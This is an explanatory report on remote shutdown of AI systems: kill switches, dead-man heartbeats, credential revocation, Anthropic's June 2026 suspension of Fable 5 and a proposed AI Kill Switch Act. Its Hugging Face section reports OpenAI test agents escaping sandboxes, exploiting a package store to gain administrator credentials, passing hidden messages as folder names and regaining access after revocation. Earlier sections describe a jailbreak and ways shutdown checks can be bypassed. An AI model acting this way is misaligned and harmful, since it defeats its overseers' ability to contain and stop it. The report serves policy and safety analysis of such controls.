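# Remote shutdown, heartbeat licenses and dead-man switches for deployed AI agents

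## The parts of a remote shutdown mechanism

A remote shutdown mechanism stops a computer system without anyone touching the machine it runs on. Phone makers offer one for stolen handsets, and software companies use others to end free trials or retire old products. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes similar safety systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process in hazardous conditions. For AI, the popular name is "kill switch", which covers anything that rapidly interrupts a system's operation or restricts what the system can do during a harmful incident.

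Interest in remote shutdown rose sharply in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In November, a panel advising California's governor recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It also recommended making developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Officials need legal authority to order a shutdown, but carrying it out requires a component that can stop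 the system and a person who can reach that component.

### What there is to stop

An *agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer) or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). A trained model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Most businesses don't have the weights and instead use a *hosted model*, which they reach over a network and which runs only on servers that its provider controls or contracts for. A *model copy* is a set of weights running on machines outside the developer's control.

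The rest of the agent is called the *harness*, the program that sends text to the model, reads the reply and executes the action. The Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, which draws on Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, gives its size as 20 to 30 lines of code. A bare harness can be that small, but commercial ones are far longer.

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The harness runs on a rented cloud server. Every morning it opens a mailbox, passes each new invoice to a hosted model, compares the model's answer with the order book and instructs the bank to pay. One day it starts paying some invoices twice.

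The model's provider can close the wholesaler's account, after which the harness gets errors instead of answers. This stops the agent only if nobody has set up the harness to switch to another provider. Nguyen describes a chain of substitutes, from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to models from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese model hosted abroad.

If the wholesaler ends the agent program instead, the program sends no further instructions, but any it sent earlier are now with the bank. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece, gives a similar example in which stopping the agent may not cancel a payment it has already requested, so someone has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to halt. Ending one program also doesn't end a second copy on another machine, which would hold the same keys.

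Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to services without anyone having to find every copy of the agent. A credential is a secret that proves to a service that the caller may use it, and *revocation* means cancelling that permission before it expires. An agent usually has several credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists API keys, OAuth grants (by which a user lends a program some access without giving it a password), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and sessions that are already open. Once the bank cancels its credential, the agent can no longer pay anyone, but it can still read the mail and write to suppliers until someone cancels those permissions too.

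Cutting the server's network connection disables more, because the harness loses the bank, the mailbox and the hosted model at once. It does less against an agent that uses a model copy on the same machine, since that agent keeps computing and can still change local files. The remaining option is to cut the hardware's power. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the Arizona Daily Star that at the scale of one building a kill switch could be "trivially easy", like pulling a plug. But the wholesaler only rents its server and does not know which plug powers it. Large AI systems also run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

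The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in interim advice of August 20, 2026. It advised that organizations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may require not only stopping the AI process but also quickly restricting network access and interrupting traffic between the agent and the servers that run its model. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent program, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible, which gives a defender several points at which to interrupt the agent.

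### Kill signals and dead-man switches

These stops can be triggered by a *kill signal*, which is a message that makes the system stop when it arrives, or by a *dead-man switch*, which stops the system when an expected message fails to arrive. The term "dead-man switch" comes from machinery. On many European railways, the driver holds down a pedal and must briefly release it about every thirty seconds. If the driver collapses, the train brakes automatically, without anyone else having to notice.

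If something blocks a kill signal, the system keeps running, and the owner may not know that the message was lost. A dead-man switch stops the system when something blocks a renewal. An attacker who wants to keep a system running can therefore defeat a kill signal by jamming the channel, but has to forge renewals or remove the check to defeat a dead-man switch. The drawback of a dead-man switch is that it can also stop systems that have done nothing wrong. This happens to every system that depends on the owner's renewal server when that server breaks down, and anyone who can jam the channel can cause it deliberately.

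In software, the expected message is usually part of a *heartbeat*, the regular exchange that renews a running system's permission. (Some agent products instead use the word for a scheduled wake-up at which the agent looks for new work.) The permission is often an *expiring license*, a signed permission to run that lapses at a set time, or after a set amount of use, unless the issuer renews it. The issuer signs it by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced and that others can verify, so the system cannot write a license for itself. The system could still record an old renewal and replay it, so each request includes a *nonce*, a number used only once, and the issuer signs a reply containing that number. An old reply is not accepted because its number doesn't match the new request.

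Expiry is a more reliable way to end a permission than revocation in one respect, because it needs only a correct clock, while a revocation has to reach whoever checks the permission and can get lost just as a kill signal can. Cloud services already offer time-bound credentials that work this way. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommended them to IT Brew as a kind of ticking clock, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity", and the NCSC likewise wants credentials to have the shortest workable lifetime.

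The *run-on time*, how long a system keeps working after its owner decides to stop it, measures how well the shutdown mechanism performs. If the wholesaler decides at ten o'clock and ends the program at one minute past, the run-on time is a minute, plus any time the bank spends carrying out instructions it already has. If a license expires but cannot be revoked, the run-on time can be as long as the license's remaining term. The run-on time excludes the hours or days before anyone noticed the double payments, although that delay may well do more harm.

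A designer must also decide what happens when the check breaks down. If the check cannot reach a result, a *fail-open* design lets the system run and a *fail-closed* design stops it. A heartbeat that fails open does not work as a dead-man switch, because blocking the renewal leaves the system running, just as blocking a kill signal would. Companies still have a good reason to choose fail-open checks, since network faults are common, attacks are rare, and customers do not tolerate software that stops whenever the connection drops. Many compromise on a grace period, which lets the system run without renewal for a limited time before it stops, but this increases run-on time.

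Procedures that people carry out can also fail open or closed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As written, the rule fails closed, because responders must pause if they are in doubt. But according to Axios, the responders do the pausing themselves, so the rule could fail open if they miss the alert. OpenAI says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would remove the dependence on responders.

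### The enforcement point

Every mechanism has an *enforcement point*, the component that halts the work when permission is missing. How well a mechanism works depends on where this component sits and who controls it. Even with perfect signatures and a heartbeat every ten seconds, a mechanism can be worthless if the party it is supposed to restrain controls the enforcement point.

The easiest place to put a check is inside the program. Before each action, the wholesaler's harness could look up a permission on the owner's server and exit if it found none. This works well against faults and accidents, but anyone who can edit the program can delete the check, including an agent with write access to its own code. Commercial products therefore try to move the check outside the program. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the kill switch as a separate control plane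 (software that administers other software), outside the harness and the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override or disable it.

The owner has more control when a service the agent depends on performs the check. Even if the agent rewrites all of its own code, a bank will still reject a payment that lacks a valid credential. The NCSC's advice goes further by using proxies, intermediary servers that add the credential to a request on its way out. The agent never holds the credential, so whoever runs the proxy can stop the agent by no longer adding it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a similar product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services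 that accept only those credentials, but it cannot be true when the agent uses a credential it obtained elsewhere.

A check by a service is also more effective when the service is hard to replace. The wholesaler's agent can switch to another language model in seconds if someone has set up the account, but it cannot find another bank that holds the wholesaler's money.

A check can also be built into the hardware, below all the software. Axios recalls a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank believes they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches among possible controls at data centers, along with limits on interconnects,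 the links that let many chips work as one. Hardware can also support a check made elsewhere through *attestation*, a signed statement by the hardware about which hardware and software are running. A license server that receives this statement can refuse to renew the license of a machine whose program has been altered. This partly fixes the weakness of a software check, but only as long as the key inside the chip stays secret from whoever has physical possession of the chip.

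### Levels and owners

CSET's guide sorts the ways to stop an AI system by *intervention level*, from the hardware and physical infrastructure that run it up to the software and communications that let it act. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control of the switch and can execute a shutdown order. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad, and broader ones stop more unrelated work. For example, a network-level owner can block one address or disconnect many, and an infrastructure-level owner can shut down one chip or an entire data center.

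The guide notes that the intervention owner "may not necessarily be the developer or owner of the technology". In the wholesaler's case, the company that trained the model controls only one of the five switches. The cloud company controls the server and its network connection, the bank and the mail service control their own credentials, and the wholesaler controls the program. If the wholesaler had downloaded a copy of the model, the developer would control none of the switches. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software vendor ThoughtSpot, adds that location is a poor guide to control, because an application in a Frankfurt data center may call a model hosted elsewhere and rely on identity services that operate across several jurisdictions. IT Brew notes that when AI comes as part of business software, either the vendor or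 the customer's chief information officer might claim control of the shutdown button. Earlier NCSC guidance, summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advises organizations to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it.

An owner who can stop a system may still not do so. Vermeer points out that switching off a data center interrupts every customer in it and exposes the company to claims, so a company with no liability for *failing* to act has little reason to act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly. Cutting grid power may not stop the system anyway, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Oren Perez's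 paper *The Law of Stop* suggests that such legal gaps are common. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Perez found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, and in four out of five of those the missing element was legal rather than technical. The exact share depends on what counts as usable, but the finding suggests that better switches would address the smaller part of the problem.

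Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone who orders a shutdown to know where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

### The cases

The seven cases below start with the developer's own servers and move outward. The first is the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, where the provider controls the computation itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were OpenAI's, but some of the important credentials belonged to others. Web certificates, which let browsers verify websites, and Adobe's retirement of its Flash browser plug-in come from ordinary software, which has a far longer record than AI of permissions expiring on millions of machines at once. WannaCry, a self-spreading malicious program from 2017, checked a single web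 domain, and that check accidentally worked as a kill switch on computers its makers had never owned. The last two cases involve AI on machines in other people's hands: model copies that arrive encrypted and need a key from a remote server, and chips that stop computing when their license lapses.

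## Shutting off a hosted model: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and the AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched both off for every customer three days later. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. It took an evening to stop the models and nearly three weeks to bring them back, even though this was an easy test of remote shutdown, since both models were hosted and no agent was trying to prevent it.

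### The evening of June 12

The order began with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude models through its cloud business, found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

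Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, unsuccessfully asking Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the callers did not explain. The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. A written order from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

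The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, wherever that person is. To comply and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. A provider can sort requests only by information it has already collected, and Anthropic had not collected this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

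The government seems to have wanted this result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realizing that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Lutnick's authority to do this is doubtful. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never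 to bar all foreign nationals worldwide from a product. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for public AI systems. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied the same evening while objecting in public.

Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC on June 13 (8:50 p.m. in Washington), according to the outage tracker IsDown (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., Axios reports. The models therefore ran for at most four hours and 40 minutes after the written order, and for about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. The run-on time is unknown because Anthropic does not say in either of its statements when it decided to comply. Since Anthropic was negotiating with officials that day, the technical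 work may have taken much less than four hours.

### Refusal at the gateway

A customer's program uses a hosted model by sending a request that contains the model's name, the input text and a key that identifies the account. The request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the key and the name and forwards acceptable requests to the machines holding the model's weights. To withdraw a model, the provider sets the gateway to return an error for any request that names it.

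The provider therefore enforces the shutdown on its own systems. The customer's program doesn't have to check a license or obey a kill signal, and rewriting it doesn't get around the shutdown, because the program cannot compute the model's answers without the weights. The shutdown leaves the weights in place, so the provider can reverse it, but anyone who could bypass the gateway could still use the model.

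The developer's post *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours* reports that requests naming either suspended model returned errors, while programs that named any other model were unaffected. Providers routinely do the same thing when they retire old models. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces, for example, told its readers that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would retire on June 15 and that requests to them would fail from that date. The June 12 suspension was in effect a retirement without notice, and it relied on a mechanism that engineers had used often, unlike most emergency controls.

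Anthropic could not cut off all access by itself because it also sells its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which have their own customers and gateways. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The tracker's copy of that notice is timed at 1:26 a.m. on June 13. The time appears to be in UTC, which would make it 9:26 p.m. on June 12 in Washington, about half an hour after Anthropic's own notice.

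The shutdown also affected companies that offered Fable 5 through their own services. GitHub (2026), which had added the model to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day, suspended it across all versions of Copilot on June 12. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway connects customers to outside models, did not report that requests to Fable 5 were failing until the next morning. A reseller that only forwards requests loses the model as soon as the upstream company refuses them, even if the reseller does nothing. A cloud company that serves the model from its own machines has to shut it off itself, so for customers of AWS, Google and Microsoft, the shutdown depended on those companies as much as on Anthropic.

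### What happened to the agents

An agent makes a separate request for each step of its work, so a working agent would have lost access to the model at its next step. AWS, GitHub and Netlify did not say in their notices whether answers already in progress could finish.

The agent's next step depended on whether its harness had a fallback. Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model that Anthropic sold. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and that its customers had no downtime. Cosmic is promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible because the switch requires little more than changing the model's name in each request.

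Anthropic withdrew the model, but agents that had been using it carried on with their tasks and credentials. Withdrawing the model was enough for the Commerce Department, which wanted to deny people that model's abilities. It would have been close to useless for stopping a particular agent that was doing damage, because the agent might have continued with a slightly weaker model a few seconds later. To stop an agent at the provider, someone has to block its account from every model, and this works only if the agent has no account elsewhere.

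### Narrower measures

Providers can restrict a hosted model in several ways without withdrawing it, and Anthropic used some of them on the same family of models in 2026.

The narrowest option is to disable one capability. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous. From launch, Fable 5's safeguards redirected queries on some topics to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. During the suspension, the company trained another classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A classifier is less dependable than a gateway that rejects requests by model name, because it has to recognize the forbidden behavior however a user presents it.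 Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Blocking an account cuts off all of one customer's access without affecting other customers. Some weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, the restricted line of models Anthropic had introduced in April. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Blocking works when the provider knows who its customer is, as it does with a vetted partner, but a member of the public can open a second account.

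A provider can also throttle a model by slowing its answers or capping how much each customer may use. An agent held to one request a minute can still do harm, but people have more time to notice. Providers already have the tools to do this because they limit usage for commercial reasons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7.

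The provider can also shut down the machines that run the model. Customers get no answer, just as when the gateway refuses their requests. But a shutdown also ends requests already in progress and stops uses that do not pass through the customer gateway, such as a developer's own experiments. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so refusing customers' requests would not necessarily have stopped them.

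*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how ready such controls are in general. It classifies 20 mechanisms for governing AI at *inference*, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compared each mechanism with documentation from four commercial providers and rated its readiness on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. The ratings are one person's judgments, although a second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

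Each of the fifteen top ratings means only that some large provider runs the underlying technology, not that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or survive an attack. Ansari assesses resistance to attack separately, according to who the adversary is and how capable. The favorable results hold only when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. No mechanism is adequate when that company is itself the adversary and has a state's resources. On June 12 the company was willing to comply and its users were ordinary customers, so the suspension provides evidence about the easiest of Ansari's cases and very little about the others.

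### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair statutory process. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The bill would create a statutory process run by the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

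The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website applies to AI systems whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill covers a company if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

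Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

Stopping inference and ending access are separate items, corresponding to cutting computing power and refusing requests at the gateway. The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as throttling, disabling a capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Many of Anthropic's customers improvised the last of these in June by moving to Opus 4.8.

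The Secretary may order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
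- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary checks compliance by audit or inspection. The bill sets no maximum number of hours, so a company and the government could disagree about whether a shutdown like the one on the evening of June 12 was fast enough.

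A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would ruin it. Herrera and Nolan report that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. A company of that size could pay $20 million a day for months. The bill also lets the government ask a federal court to intervene, which is probably the stronger tool against the largest developers.

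The bill was still in committee in late October 2026. It had 12 cosponsors, ten of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

### The bill and the incidents behind it

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news article on his website, directly links the two. But the draft is dated July 13, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach eight days later, on July 21. The draft is also a poor fit for the breach.

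The main difficulty is that the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Companies test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and without this exclusion they would have to report every successful test as an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, so on the plainest reading the breach would not count. The Department of Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that phrase. Limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment would make clear that such a breach counts.

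It is also unclear how the bill treats models that are not yet on sale, such as one of the two OpenAI models in the breach. The revenue test refers to income from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, a model cannot qualify until the year after it first earns revenue, which excludes unreleased models. Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026 and had no sales in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's large AI systems, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably qualify through their older products, and the duty to maintain a shutdown capability might then extend to unreleased models. The Secretary could resolve this by rule, because the bill requires both definitions to be updated within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

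PYMNTS reports that Lieu and Moran also cited the events of June 12 in their press release. None of the bill's four triggers applies to those events, because Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a test, nobody died, and the model did what its user asked. If the bill had been law in June, officials who wanted Fable 5 offline would still have needed the export rules.

### The case for the bill and the objections to it

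Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Five advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, supplied statements of support. The events of June are good evidence that a clear process is needed. The government gave Anthropic a deadline by telephone, then sent an unpublished letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, and relied on a law meant for other purposes. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would have to make a formal determination, report it to Congress and defend it in court if the company appealed.

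TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that shutdown orders would interrupt businesses that depend on the models. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as fallback to older versions, when writing the rules, but it gives customers no right to a transition period.

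The "loss-of-control" trigger seems to me the weakest part of the drafting, because it has no minimum level of harm. A model pursuing a goal its operator did not intend could be taking over a power station, or it could be a coding assistant that misread its instructions and changed a setting without permission. The bill relies on its proportionality requirement to distinguish these cases, which gives the Secretary a great deal of discretion.

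The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires a finding that an incident has already occurred. The bill mentions a credible risk of an incident only in the part about what companies must be able to do, and the Secretary cannot issue an order based on that risk alone.

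Unlike the proposal from California's advisory panel, the bill does not explicitly require companies to demonstrate a shutdown in advance. The Secretary verifies compliance after an order, when a failure would already be harmful. Regular drills would cause little disruption compared with the events they prepare for, and would show whether the cloud partners can be reached.

### The cost of using the switch

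Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the jailbreak. The benefit of cutting them off is in dispute. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

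Officials disagreed. One told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself. When Anthropic's engineers came to Washington with changes to the safeguards, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency told them the changes were not good enough, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

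Restoring the models took far longer than stopping them, almost entirely because people had to agree to bring them back. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, with the cloud platforms to follow. Some customers did not return even then. Cosmic, for example, left the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 on that model unless their owners switched them back manually.

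These costs affect how willing an owner is to act. Anthropic quickly cut off one telecommunications company when the government asked. When asked to withdraw its newest product from the whole market, shortly after filing to list its shares, it resisted for most of a day and complied only after receiving a letter that threatened penalties. The two requests differed in other ways too, but a provider will presumably always find it easier to block one account than to take down a flagship model.

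Users can also press a company to restore a model after it has been shut off. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Nobody had ordered that withdrawal on safety grounds, and OpenAI was free to reverse it. A company that had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous would face the same complaints, along with those of businesses that had built products on the model, and would have to resist them for as long as the danger lasted.

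### Weights held elsewhere

These controls work only while the provider and its partners hold the only copies of the weights, since a copy elsewhere can run without sending requests to any gateway. Ansari therefore considers platform controls less effective for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for models running on consumer hardware. H.R. 9917 has a similar gap because its definition of a covered company centers on hosted services. The Secretary must consider how developers make their weights available when updating that definition, but no rule can enable a developer to stop inference on a machine it does not control.

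## Revoking an agent's credentials: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When nobody can stop the model, revoking the agent's credentials may still cut it off from the services it uses. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each revoked credentials used by the same group of agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's servers throughout, so OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. It let the test continue for two weeks after the first revocation because the people in charge of the response did not understand what the agents were doing.

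### What revoking a key does

An API key is a long random string that a service gives a customer, whose programs attach it to every request so the service can identify the account. Many keys work until someone cancels them. An *access token* does the same job for a limited time and usually permits fewer actions. A program gets one by logging in or by presenting a *refresh token*, which lasts longer. If the owner revokes the access token but not the refresh token, the program can use the refresh token to get another.

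To revoke a credential, the issuer marks it invalid in its records. This has no effect until the change reaches the services that accept the credential. A service that checks every request with the issuer will refuse the next one. But many tokens carry the issuer's signature and a list of permissions so that services can verify them without contacting the issuer. A service that verifies tokens this way keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the issuer also distributes a list of revoked tokens. Other services check with the issuer but reuse the answer for a few minutes to save time, so they can accept a revoked token until they check again.

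Suppose the wholesaler's bank relies on each token check for five minutes. The bank last checked the agent's token at 9:58 a.m., and the wholesaler revokes it at 10:00. The bank will accept new instructions from the agent until 10:03. If the agent requests a payment at 10:02 and the bank makes its payments at midnight, the money leaves fourteen hours after the revocation, because the bank does not check the token again before paying.

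*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that revoking a token establishes only that the issuer no longer accepts that token. Credentials derived from it may still work, and so may cached approvals, requests already accepted and anything that never required the token. In July, agents regained access through requests that required no credential.

### The revocation of July 5

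OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to find and exploit a vulnerability in a program. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally, and many of them used the same credential to do so.

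OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes how agents came to use the package store, Artifactory, to exchange messages. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own. They did not have to break in, because the shared credential already let them write files. By late May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, and on June 26 they exploited a flaw in it to obtain administrator credentials.

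An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI finally intervened because the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4.

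The next day, responders found an administrator account that agents had created. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. OpenAI had blocked the route by which agents had become administrators and no longer gave the shared credential to new workloads. (The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists these measures under July 8, but the technical report gives the earlier dates.)

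Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. OpenAI executives acknowledged at the Black Hat security conference in August that the attempt to curtail the messaging had not entirely worked, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

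The agents did not need the cancelled credentials to do this. The rebuilt Artifactory still accepted some requests without a credential, and OpenAI found that an agent had used these to create the second message board. On July 9, agents also got Artifactory to issue them new access tokens valid for a year, which the revocation did not prevent either.

The agents also had a strong incentive to look for other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when expected tools were missing or broken. Revoking an agent's credentials while leaving it running creates the same situation. The research model had also trained while the first message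 board existed, so clearing the board did not remove what the model had learned by using it.

Agents in commercial use are probably less likely to behave this way. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that running the model with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding product, could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the incident and on a single benchmark.

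### Fourteen tokens and a signing key

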